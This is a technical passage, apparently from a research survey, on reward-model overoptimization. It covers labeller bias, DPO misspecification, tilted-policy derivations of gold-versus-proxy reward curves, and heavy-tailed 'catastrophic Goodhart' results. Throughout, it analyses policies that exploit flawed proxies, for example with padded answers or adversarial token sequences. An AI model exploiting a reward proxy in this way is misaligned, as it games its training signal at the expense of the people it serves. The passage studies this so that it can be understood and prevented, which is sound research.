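Siththaranjan and colleagues found signs of the problem in a real dataset. Some labellers had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the reward model wasn't given these instructions. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so 4% of the time, but it was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer.

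They then trained a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the low end of that range reduced the share of harmful preferences from 32% to 13% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. The range represents disagreement, so it wouldn't shrink to zero with more data. The experiment tested how reward models rank answers, not how policies behave after optimizing against them.

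### When labellers share a bias

A shared bias can be harder to detect than disagreement. Suppose all labellers overrate confident answers by 1, and otherwise choose according to the gold reward and the Bradley-Terry formula. With enough data, the reward model learns the gold reward plus 1 for confident answers. It predicts the labellers' choices as well as possible, even on new prompts, so testing it on more of their comparisons would not reveal the error. The likelihood describes the choices correctly but is wrong about how they relate to the gold reward.

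Research on inferring rewards from behaviour suggests that such errors can be serious. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct model of a person's irrationality with inference that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Boltzmann-rational people choose each option with a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry formula. The wrong assumption harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one simulation, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because they couldn't see a better one further away. If we assume the person is Boltzmann-rational, this choice implies that the distant reward is not much better than the near one.

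How much a small bias matters depends on its form. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) constructs small biases in the model of the person that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also identifies conditions, which Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so gradually improving preference models is worthwhile even if none of them is ever exactly right.

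### When the policy can't express the reward

Direct alignment can go wrong even if the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right and data are unlimited. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, trace this to the limited set of policies that a model can represent. Each policy in DPO implies a reward, so the set of rewards is limited too. If the true reward isn't in that set, DPO fits the one whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. That reward corresponds to the pseudo-true parameter in the theory of misspecified models.

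Their example has three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a reference policy that chooses each with probability 1/3. The model has a single parameter, θ, and chooses the answers with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of the first answer therefore lowers the probability of the second, which is the best answer. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises θ to fit them. With a penalty coefficient of 2, θ rises to 0.5 and the mean true reward falls from 1 to 0.88.

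If most comparisons were between the first and second answers, DPO would lower θ and the mean reward would rise, so the result depends on which pairs the developer collected. Training a separate reward model avoids the problem in this example, because an accurate one would assign the answers rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Exact optimization of the penalized objective then can't end below the reference policy's mean reward, even with this limited set of policies.

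Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction that adds variables during training, so that the implied reward no longer has to match what the policy can express. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% with the correction. This suggests that limits on what the policy can express matter in practice. But the experiment didn't measure how gold reward changes with optimization strength, so it can't show how much these limits contribute to the humps in direct alignment.

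## Does the theory predict the shape of the gold reward curve?

The theory predicts how the curve begins and shows when a peak can occur, but doesn't guarantee one. For the exact tilted policy, the gain in gold reward is at first proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, and adding the next term gives the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. Their logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning doesn't follow from the theory. The theory also implies that the gold reward eventually levels off if some answer attains the maximum proxy reward, whereas both fitted formulas keep falling forever.

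### What decides whether the gold reward rises

As λ increases, the tilted policy gives more probability to answers with above-average proxy rewards and less to the others. Differentiating the formula for π_λ gives the exact rate,

dπ_λ(y)/dλ = π_λ(y) · (r̂(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the mean proxy reward under the current policy. Multiplying both sides by any quantity f(y) and summing over the answers shows that the mean of f changes at the rate Cov(f, r̂). Three rates follow, all calculated under the current policy:

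- The mean gold reward changes at the rate Cov(g, r̂).
- The mean proxy reward changes at the rate Var(r̂).
- The KL divergence changes at the rate λ Var(r̂).

The third rate comes from differentiating KL = λr̄ − log Z(λ), which gives r̄ + λ Var(r̂) − r̄ = λ Var(r̂).

The covariance is positive when answers with higher proxy rewards also tend to have higher gold rewards. The gold curve peaks where the covariance falls through zero, where the two rewards are uncorrelated among the policy's answers. In the example of plain, thorough and padded answers, this happens at λ = 1.25 and a divergence of 0.25 nats. The policy then gives the plain answer 38% of the time, the thorough one 55% and the padded one 7%, and the mean gold reward is 0.42. Increasing λ further would still replace some plain answers with thorough ones, but the extra padded answers would lower the mean gold reward by more than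 the extra thorough ones would raise it.

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) states the first two rates for a tilt over prompts, but the calculation is the same for answers. Khalaf and colleagues derive the third for exponential families in general. They also show that a softened version of best-of-n works best at the temperature where the gold reward is uncorrelated with u, an answer's percentile by proxy reward (from 0 to 1). Ordinary best-of-n follows the same rule with log u in place of r̂, if n can vary continuously.

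Dividing the first rate by the second gives the slope of the gold reward plotted against the proxy reward, Cov(g, r̂)/Var(r̂). This is also the slope of the regression line of g on r̂ across the current policy's answers. A developer who could obtain gold scores for a sample of answers could therefore estimate whether slightly more optimization would help, without running it. They would need to calculate the covariance within each prompt and then average. Pooling answers from different prompts would add covariance that arises because some prompts get better answers than others, which optimization can't change.

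Simple noise in the proxy doesn't produce a peak in the gold reward. Gao and colleagues analyse a proxy that equals a normally distributed gold reward plus independent normal noise. The average gold reward then rises in a straight line with the proxy, with slope Var(g)/(Var(g) + Var(noise)). The tilt reweights answers by proxy reward alone, so it leaves this regression line unchanged, and the gold reward keeps rising for as long as the proxy does. Gao and colleagues concluded that the declines they measured must come from a different kind of noise or from the proxy failing on unusual text. Either explanation requires a nonlinear relationship between the average gold reward and the proxy.

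### Why the curve starts out linear in √KL

Let σ_g and σ_r be the standard deviations of the gold and proxy rewards under the reference policy, and let ρ be their correlation. For small λ, the rates above give

- gold gain ≈ λρσ_gσ_r
- KL ≈ λ²σ_r²/2

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, as before, the second line gives λ ≈ √2 d/σ_r. Substituting this into the first gives

gold gain ≈ √2 ρσ_g d.

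The proxy's scale has dropped out, so only its correlation with the gold reward matters at first. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result for a proxy equal to k times the true reward plus independent noise. On average, the true reward initially rises at a rate of k times its own variance, so even a very noisy proxy is useful at the start.

The next term requires two more averages under the reference policy. Let K be the average of (r̂ − r̄)³, which measures how lopsided the proxy rewards are, and let T be the average of (g − ḡ)(r̂ − r̄)², where ḡ is the mean gold reward. Carrying both expansions one step further gives

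gold gain ≈ αd − βd², with α = √2 ρσ_g and β = 2ρσ_gK/(3σ_r³) − T/σ_r².

This is the best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), with constants that anyone can calculate from samples of the reference policy. If the proxy rewards are symmetric around their mean, K is zero, and β is positive when answers with extreme proxy rewards, high or low, tend to have below-average gold rewards.

Setting g equal to r̂ shows that the proxy reward initially grows as √2 σ_r d. If the proxy rewards follow a normal distribution under the reference policy, this holds exactly for every λ. Korbak and colleagues had left open why reward in training grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. This result explains that growth for the tilted policy, but it may be only part of the explanation for PPO, which strays from the tilted policy. Gao and colleagues also found roughly linear growth in √KL at high divergences,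 but a straight line did not fit their best-of-n proxy scores well.

The gold reward may never fall, even if β in the expansion is positive. Suppose the gold reward of each answer is log u, so the proxy ranks every answer correctly. The gain from best-of-n is then 1 − 1/n, which always increases with n. Its expansion is √2 d − (2/3)d², a parabola that peaks at about 1.1 nats. The negative term reflects diminishing returns, and later terms in the expansion offset the parabola's decline. The expansion alone therefore does not explain why Gao and colleagues' parabola still predicted the gold reward at 10 nats.

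### Why the logarithmic formula doesn't follow

The formula d(α − β log d) has an infinite slope at the origin, whereas the slope for a tilted policy is √2 ρσ_g. No method does better near the origin than tilting towards the gold reward itself, for which ρ = 1, so the initial slope cannot exceed √2 σ_g for PPO, best-of-n or any other method. Gao and colleagues were right to suspect that their formula fails for very small d.

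At larger d, the formula may still describe PPO well, though PPO reaches the same proxy reward as the tilted policy with far more divergence. A theory of the tilted policy can't predict this excess at each stage of training, and the excess affects the shape of the curve when gold reward is plotted against d. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward would remove this problem, but the fitted formulas don't describe that plot, so comparing them with the theory is a weaker test than it may appear.

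### A peak without concentration

Two examples with normal distributions can be solved exactly. In the first, an answer is a single number y, and the reference policy draws it from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The rewards are

r̂ = y and g = y − 0.1y².

For small y the two rewards nearly agree, but the gold reward is highest at y = 5 and falls beyond it. Tilting by exp(λy) moves the normal distribution's mean to λ and leaves its variance at 1. The KL divergence is λ²/2, and the mean gold reward rises by λ − 0.1λ². Written in terms of d, the gain is exactly

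√2 d − 0.2d².

The gold reward curve peaks at λ = 5, or 12.5 nats, where the gain is 2.5. The gain falls to zero at 50 nats, and beyond that the loss grows without limit.

The posterior in this example never concentrates. It moves past the best answer at constant width because the proxy reward has no maximum. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require posterior concentration, only that the tilt keep moving probability towards higher proxy rewards after they no longer correspond to higher gold rewards.

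The example also suggests why the parabola works so far from the origin. The formula is exact whenever the proxy rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy and the average gold reward at each level of proxy reward follows a parabola. Best-of-n is not the same as the tilted policy, but in this example it stays very close to the same curve:

| n | KL (nats) | Gold gain from best-of-n | √2 d − 0.2d² |
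|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 2.54 | 2.47 |

If real proxy rewards are roughly normal and the gold reward bends away from them smoothly, a parabola fitted up to 6 nats should still be accurate at 10. This might explain why Gao and colleagues' prediction succeeded, but it is a guess. Researchers could check it by plotting gold reward against proxy reward for samples from the reference policy.

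### Concentration on the wrong answer

The second example has the same reference policy but different rewards:

r̂ = −(y − 4)²/2 and g = −(y − 2)²/2.

The proxy is highest at y = 4 and the gold reward at y = 2. Here the tilted policy is the same distribution that a statistician would get by starting from a normal prior centred on 0 and observing λ measurements with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 4λ/(1 + λ), its variance is 1/(1 + λ), and its mean gold reward is

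−[(mean − 2)² + variance]/2.

The last column of the table shows a parabola in d with the same starting point and the same peak as the real curve.

| λ | Mean of y | Standard deviation | KL (nats) | Mean gold reward | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.82 | 0.9 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| 1.13 | 2.12 | 0.69 | 2.4 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 4.8 | −0.63 | −0.65 |
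| 10 | 3.64 | 0.30 | 7.4 | −1.38 | −1.55 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 9.7 | −1.93 | −2.58 |
| 10,000 | 4.00 | 0.01 | 12.1 | −2.00 | −3.82 |

The posterior's mean reaches the best answer, y = 2, at λ = 1. The gold reward peaks slightly later because the posterior is still narrowing, and a narrower posterior gives fewer answers far from 2. Concentration itself therefore helps, and the harm comes from where the posterior concentrates.

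The gold reward then falls towards −2, its value at y = 4, and levels off there, still above the reference policy's −2.5. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) explains why such plateaus occur. When rewards are bounded, the tilted policy approaches the policy with the highest proxy reward as λ grows, so the gold reward approaches that policy's gold reward. If several answers tie for the highest proxy reward, the plateau is their average gold reward, weighted by their probabilities under π0.

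The curve must peak if the correlation is positive at the start and the plateau is below the starting value, because it rises first and ends lower. In this example the plateau is above the starting value, but the curve still peaks.

### Do measured curves reach far enough?

A language model with a maximum answer length has a finite number of possible answers, so its gold reward can't fall below that of the worst one. The unbounded loss that Gao and colleagues' formulas imply therefore can't literally occur in such a model. How far the gold reward falls before it levels off is an open question.

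Experiments may have to go far past the peak to show whether the gold reward follows a parabola or levels off. In the second example, the parabola is within 0.03 of the real curve up to 4.8 nats, which is twice the divergence at the peak. The error grows to 0.17 at about three times the peak's divergence and 0.65 at about four times. The longest best-of-n experiment by Gao and colleagues reached 10 nats, so in a case like this one it could reveal a plateau only if the peak came before about 2.5 nats, or n = 32.

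Real answers are likely to require much more divergence. A policy must move −log π0(y*) nats from the reference policy to put all its probability on one answer y*. If each token adds about 1 nat, a 300-token answer requires about 300 nats, and best-of-n would need about e³⁰⁰ samples to find it. The gold reward could level off much earlier if thousands of similar answers, such as versions of the same padded text, had nearly the same rewards.

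Reinforcement learning can reach such distances, but nobody has measured whether the gold reward levels off there. The flat curves that Wang and colleagues measured aren't good evidence of a plateau, because the KL penalty probably kept the policy from moving much further. A gold reward that stayed level while the KL divergence kept rising would be evidence for the theory's plateau.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much best-of-n can reveal about the answers that a proxy ranks highest. If two gold rewards agree on all answers except the fraction δ that the proxy ranks highest, their best-of-n curves differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of the gold reward. For the top millionth of answers and n = 60,000, the limit is 5.8% of the range, so the measured curve would look much the same whether those answers were excellent or terrible. Gui and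 colleagues conclude that no finite pool of samples can establish that the gold reward keeps rising once n exceeds the size of the pool.

### How many turning points can the curve have?

Khalaf and colleagues claim that the mean gold reward always rises, always falls, or has exactly one turning point. Their theorem covers any bounded gold reward and any method, including best-of-n, that steadily shifts probability towards higher proxy ranks as its setting increases. The theorem is false as stated, as an earlier example with two turning points showed. An example with simpler arithmetic makes the mistake easier to find.

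Let the gold reward be 1 for answers with proxy ranks between 0.5 and 0.7 or between 0.99 and 1, and 0 for all others. The highest of n ranks falls between a and b with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, so the mean gold reward under best-of-n is

(0.7ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) + (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

| n | From ranks 0.5 to 0.7 | From the top 1% | Mean gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.240 | 0.020 | 0.260 |
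| 10 | 0.027 | 0.096 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.634 | 0.634 |

The curve peaks at n = 2, falls to its lowest point at n = 10 and then climbs towards 1. The sudden jumps in the gold reward don't cause this shape, since smoothing them slightly would barely change the numbers.

The proof starts from a correct formula for the slope of the curve. With n treated as continuous, the slope is the average of

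g(u) · (1/n + log u)

over the ranks that best-of-n selects. The second factor is negative at low ranks and positive at high ones, and the gold reward is never negative, so the product changes sign at most once as u increases. The proof then applies a theorem by Karlin on families of distributions like this one. If a fixed function of u changes sign once, its average changes sign at most once as n varies. But the function here is not fixed, because it contains n. Its sign changes at u = e^(−1/n), which is 0.37 for n = 1, 0.61 for n = 2 and 0.90 for n = 10. The good answers between ranks 0.5 and 0.7 are above this point at first and below it later, so they initially raise the slope and then lower it.

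The argument would also wrongly rule out the usual kind of overoptimization, in which the gold reward rises and then falls. Karlin's theorem preserves the order of the signs, and in this case negative comes before positive. If the theorem applied, the gold reward could fall and then rise, but never rise and then fall.

Gui and colleagues prove a version that works. Let Q(u) be the average gold reward of answers with proxy rank u. Integration by parts gives the gain from drawing one more sample as

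∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is never negative, and the part that can change sign, dQ, doesn't depend on n. A theorem of the kind Khalaf and colleagues wanted to use therefore applies, and the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than Q. If Q rises and then falls, the curve has at most one peak. In the counterexample Q goes up, down and up again, so the curve can have both turning points in the table.

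The same condition is enough for the tilted policy. Suppose the average gold reward at a given proxy reward rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases. For any constant c, the difference between this average and c is positive on at most one interval. This difference doesn't depend on how strongly the policy is tilted, so Karlin's theorem applies, and the policy's mean gold reward can rise above c and fall back below it only once as the tilt gets stronger. Since this holds for every c, the curve has at most one peak.

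Khalaf and colleagues repeated the theorem without the extra condition in their slides for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The error matters in practice because HedgeTune, their method for choosing n, looks for a point where the slope is zero. In the counterexample, it could stop at n = 2, where the mean gold reward is 0.26, although n = 100 gives 0.63. Their synthetic experiment could not have exposed the problem because they set the proxy equal to the gold reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. The gold reward therefore rose and then fell, as the repaired theorem requires.

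Even when Q has a single peak, the best-of-n curve may fall from the start. Khalaf and colleagues infer the curve's initial direction from the slope of the gold reward at the lowest proxy ranks. But best-of-n starts at n = 1, where all ranks are equally likely, so the direction depends on all of them. If the gold reward at proxy rank u is −(u − 0.1)², it rises at the lowest ranks, but its mean falls from −0.24 for a single draw to −0.38 for the higher-ranked of two.

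Gui and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models were given the question, no accuracy curve had a statistically supported decline. When they were given only the answer, one clearly did. Accuracy on MATH-500 under the Tulu reward model peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, and by n = 256 it had fallen 6 percentage points from the peak. Q had also turned down, as the theorem requires. The top 1% of answers were 5.4 points more accurate than average with the question included, but 3.1 points less accurate without it. In a larger public dataset with 32 answers per prompt, failures among the highest-ranked answers were rare, and all of them involved code generation.

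### The geometric explanation

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the peak without Bayesian ideas. It studies Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. It represents a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. A policy's expected reward depends only on how far its point lies in that direction.

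An optimizer that always moves in the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest starts by moving in a straight line through the solid. The true reward rises along this line if the angle between the proxy and true directions is less than 90°. When the optimizer hits a face, it has to turn and move along it. The true reward may start to fall after this turn or any later one.

The true reward can peak even with a single choice among three actions. Suppose the proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3, the true rewards are 0, 3 and 2, and the actions start with equal probabilities. Following the steepest increase in proxy reward reduces the first action's probability to zero and raises the other two to 40% and 60%. The mean true reward rises from 1.67 to 2.4. After that, the proxy reward can increase only by shifting probability from the second action to the third, which lowers the mean true reward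 to 2.

This account agrees with the covariance rule at the start. For a single choice with a uniform reference policy, the cosine of the angle between the two rewards is their correlation, so an angle below 90° means a positive covariance. The accounts differ later because here the true reward changes at a constant rate along each straight segment, and that rate changes only at a face. A tilted policy never gives any possible answer a probability of exactly zero, so it never reaches a face, and the slope of the true reward changes gradually.

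Steepest ascent also ignores how rare an answer is under the reference policy. In the example of plain, thorough and padded answers, it would move probability directly from the plain answer to the padded one, and the gold reward would fall from the start. The tilted policy multiplies existing probabilities, so the padded answer, which starts at 1%, stays rare for a while and the thorough answer gains first. The early improvement in this example therefore depends on the prior assigning low probability to the answer that exploits the proxy.

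Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true reward declines in grid worlds, random decision processes and trees. They drew random pairs of reward functions and mixed each pair to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. One of their two training methods gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. For a single decision, this produces exactly the tilted policy with a uniform reference policy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments (30,400 data points in total). That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models, but it shows that an imperfect proxy often causes no decline.

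They also derived a rule for stopping early. It assumes a maximum angle between the two rewards and stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below a threshold set by that angle. The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but it lowered the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. If the real angle is larger than the assumed one, the decline can be as bad as without the rule.

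## What happens when the proxy's errors have heavy tails?

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Some policies then get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy and gaining nothing in gold reward. But open reward models seem to have light tails on ordinary text, so heavy tails probably don't explain the measured declines in gold reward. Errors that depend on the quality of the answer are a more likely cause.

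### When there is no tilted policy

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call the proxy reward's distribution under the reference policy heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. For example, a distribution where this probability is t^(−2) has a heavy tail, while normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

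The tail matters because the formula for the tilted policy divides by Z(λ), the average of exp(λ r̂) under π0. If r̂ is normally distributed under π0, Z(λ) is finite for every λ. If the chance that r̂ exceeds t is e^(−t), Z(λ) is finite only for λ below 1, and the mean proxy reward of the tilted policy, 1/(1 − λ), grows without limit as λ approaches 1. If r̂ has a heavy tail, Z(λ) is infinite for every positive λ. The tilted policy then does not exist, so there is no posterior over outputs to concentrate, and the penalized objective has no maximum, however large the penalty.

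### A large gain for almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under π0, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has a mean proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from π0 below ε. They construct such a policy by raising the total probability of answers that score above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and slightly lowering the probability of all other answers.

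Suppose the chance of exceeding t is t^(−2), and let t be 1,000,000 and c be 5,000. The reference policy produces an answer above the threshold with probability 10^(−12), and the new policy does so with probability 0.005. The divergence is

0.005 log(0.005/10^(−12)) + 0.995 log(0.995/(1 − 10^(−12))) ≈ 0.11 nats.

Each of these answers scores more than 1,000,000, so they add more than 5,000 to the mean proxy reward. Their average score is in fact 2,000,000, which makes the gain about 10,000. Raising t while keeping c at 5,000 gives the same gain for less divergence:

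| Threshold t | Probability above t in the new policy | KL (nats) | Largest possible gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 5% | 0.95 | 1.38 |
| 10⁶ | 0.5% | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 10⁸ | 0.005% | 0.0013 | 0.05 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.00005% | 0.000015 | 0.006 |

The last column assumes that the gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, in which case a divergence of K nats can raise its mean by at most √(2K). Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that the possible gain in any light-tailed reward goes to zero as the divergence does. They call the combination of unlimited proxy reward and no gain in gold reward "catastrophic Goodhart". This result doesn't require the error to be independent of the gold reward.

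The KL divergence falls because raising the probability of the rare answers to c/t takes about (c/t) log(ct) nats, which shrinks to zero as t grows. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t), the divergence would stay close to c nats for any large t.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. An algorithm that learns from its own samples would need about 10¹² draws from the reference policy to get one answer above 1,000,000. Kwa and colleagues expect that, under an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, which might also raise the gold reward. They worry more about a fixed cap on the divergence, because a policy at the cap can still raise its proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme, and this may reduce ordinary quality.

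Best-of-n is much less exposed. With the same tail, it needs about 32 million samples, or 16 nats, for a proxy gain of 10,000.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different penalty, the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. The order-2 version is the log of the average ratio π/π0 under the new policy, and it is 17 nats for every row of the table. The paper proves that limiting the Rényi divergence limits the proxy gain, but only for tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This excludes power laws such as t^(−2).

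To test the penalty, Zhang and colleagues made a small reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping the signs. The gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. The comparison is imperfect because a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same coefficient gives a stronger penalty, which may have stopped the policy earlier.

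### Finite outputs and bounded scores

If answer length is limited, scores are bounded and a tilted policy exists for every λ. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed curve up to its limit.

A maximum score limits the proxy gain and keeps the KL divergence needed for a given gain from shrinking to zero. But if scores in the example stop at 1,000,000, putting 0.5% of the probability on the maximum still adds about 5,000 to the average proxy score, at a KL divergence of only 0.11 nats.

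The tilted policy also changes abruptly. Answers with the maximum score have a probability of 10^(−12) under π0, but at λ = 0.000028 they have about half the tilted policy's probability. At the same λ, an answer that scores 100 has gained only 0.3% in probability relative to one that scores 0. The policy therefore concentrates on the extreme answers before it much favors moderately high-scoring ones, as in LawrenceC's example of one adversarial sentence.

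### Light-tailed, independent errors

The proxy is r̂ = g + e, where g is the gold reward and e is the error. Kwa and colleagues proved that if g and e are independent and light-tailed, and g has no upper limit, the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero.

The tilt factor splits into exp(λg) · exp(λe), so if the gold reward g and the error e are independent, it tilts each separately. The gold reward then has the same distribution as if the developer had optimized g directly at the same λ. Tilting the error adds divergence without changing the gold reward's distribution.

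The theorem needs a stronger condition than the one stated, because the definition of a light tail includes exponential tails. If g is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the chance that e exceeds t is e^(−t), the gold gain equals λ, but no tilted policy exists once λ reaches 1, so the gain never reaches 1. The argument works if the average of exp(λ r̂) is finite for every λ.

Normal distributions satisfy this condition, and with them gold reward has diminishing returns but never falls. If g and e are independent and both have a standard deviation of 1, a tilted policy at K nats has a proxy gain of 2√K and a gold gain of √K. The first unit of gold reward takes 1 nat, the second 3 and the third 5. On average, half of any high proxy score is error, which is regression to the mean, so the gap between proxy and gold keeps widening as K grows.

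### What an extreme score reveals

Methods that simply select high scores don't need a tilted policy, but the tail of the error still matters. Suppose half of all answers have a gold reward of 1 and the rest 0. A score of s could come from a good answer with an error of s − 1 or a bad one with an error of s. The chance that the answer is good depends on how much likelier the smaller error is:

| Proxy score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
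|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

A Laplace distribution has exponential tails, while Student's t has power-law tails. (All three error distributions have a scale of 1.) With a power law, errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally likely, so we learn almost nothing about the answer from a score of 100.

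Gui and colleagues proved this pattern for any bounded gold reward with independent error. As n grows, best-of-n approaches the highest gold reward with normal errors, a plateau below it with Laplace errors, and the reference policy's average with power-law errors. With power-law errors, the gold reward rises and then falls back to where it started. Kwa and colleagues proved similar results for accepting only answers above a threshold when the gold reward is unbounded.

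The gold reward can start to fall too late for an experiment to detect. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with n up to 512, it always declined when the proxy's errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, although it must eventually return to its starting value.

### Weak, strong and benign forms of Goodhart's law

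El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask whether the proxy and the goal are still correlated among the highest-scoring options. They assume independent errors and look at ever smaller top fractions:

- If the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation reaches exactly zero and the average goal stops rising. They call this a weak Goodhart's law.
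- If the error follows a power law instead, the correlation turns negative, which they call a strong Goodhart's law. The average goal falls back to its value without selection.
- If both follow power laws, the correlation approaches 1 when the error has the thinner tail, and turns negative when the error's tail is thicker.

An option with a low goal value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and when errors follow a power law, the larger the required error, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. Among the options that pass, those with low goal values therefore tend to score highest, which produces the negative correlation. Even a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal can become counterproductive when someone selects less than about the top 14% of options.

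When the goal and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal falls toward zero very slowly as selection tightens. If the goal and error have equal variance, the correlation is 0.71 overall, 0.30 in the top 1% of proxy scores and 0.18 in the top millionth. The average goal value still rises, from 1.9 standard deviations above the mean in the top 1% to 3.5 in the top millionth. The correlation falls only because the selected scores are so close together that their differences predict little about the goal.

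Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign. They drop the independence assumption and define each form mainly by what happens to the goal in the limit:

| Form | Correlation among the highest scores | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
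| Strong | Not specified | Approaches its minimum |

By these definitions, the uniform goal with power-law error is a weak case, because the goal returns to its average instead of falling to its minimum.

For jointly normal goals and errors, Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that the correlation always goes to zero, even if the two are dependent. If the goal varies more than the error, the average goal still grows in proportion to the threshold. By the same formula, the average goal falls from the start if the error varies more than the goal and cancels it strongly enough to make the proxy and the goal negatively correlated overall. With jointly normal rewards, the average goal can therefore rise steadily or fall steadily as the threshold increases, but it can't rise and then fall.

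In their strong case, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be larger for options with lower goal values. The goal value is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1. In one version, the probability that the error exceeds x is x^(−2), and the average goal value among options with a proxy score above 100 is about 0.0001, compared with 1 across all options.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

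Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove it, because heavy tails in the error and the gold reward could cancel.

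Sampling can't reveal very rare answers, so they also searched for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's text, but was extremely improbable. Using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. They didn't rule out that a stronger search would find something worse.

Later evidence is mostly consistent with this. *BEACON* (2025) found roughly normal scores from a Nemotron reward model for both correct and incorrect answers, with occasional low outliers. Zhang and colleagues write that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, report tails ranging from light to heavy, but they use these terms differently. Their scores are bounded, and they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum.

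Deliberate attacks can produce extreme scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to send token sequences directly to an 8-billion-parameter reward model, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the gold reward rose and then fell. However, these scores came from the trained policy's outputs, while the theorems concern the tail of scores for the reference policy's outputs.

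### How light-tailed errors can cause a decline

The gold reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, which shouldn't happen if the proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, though they also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

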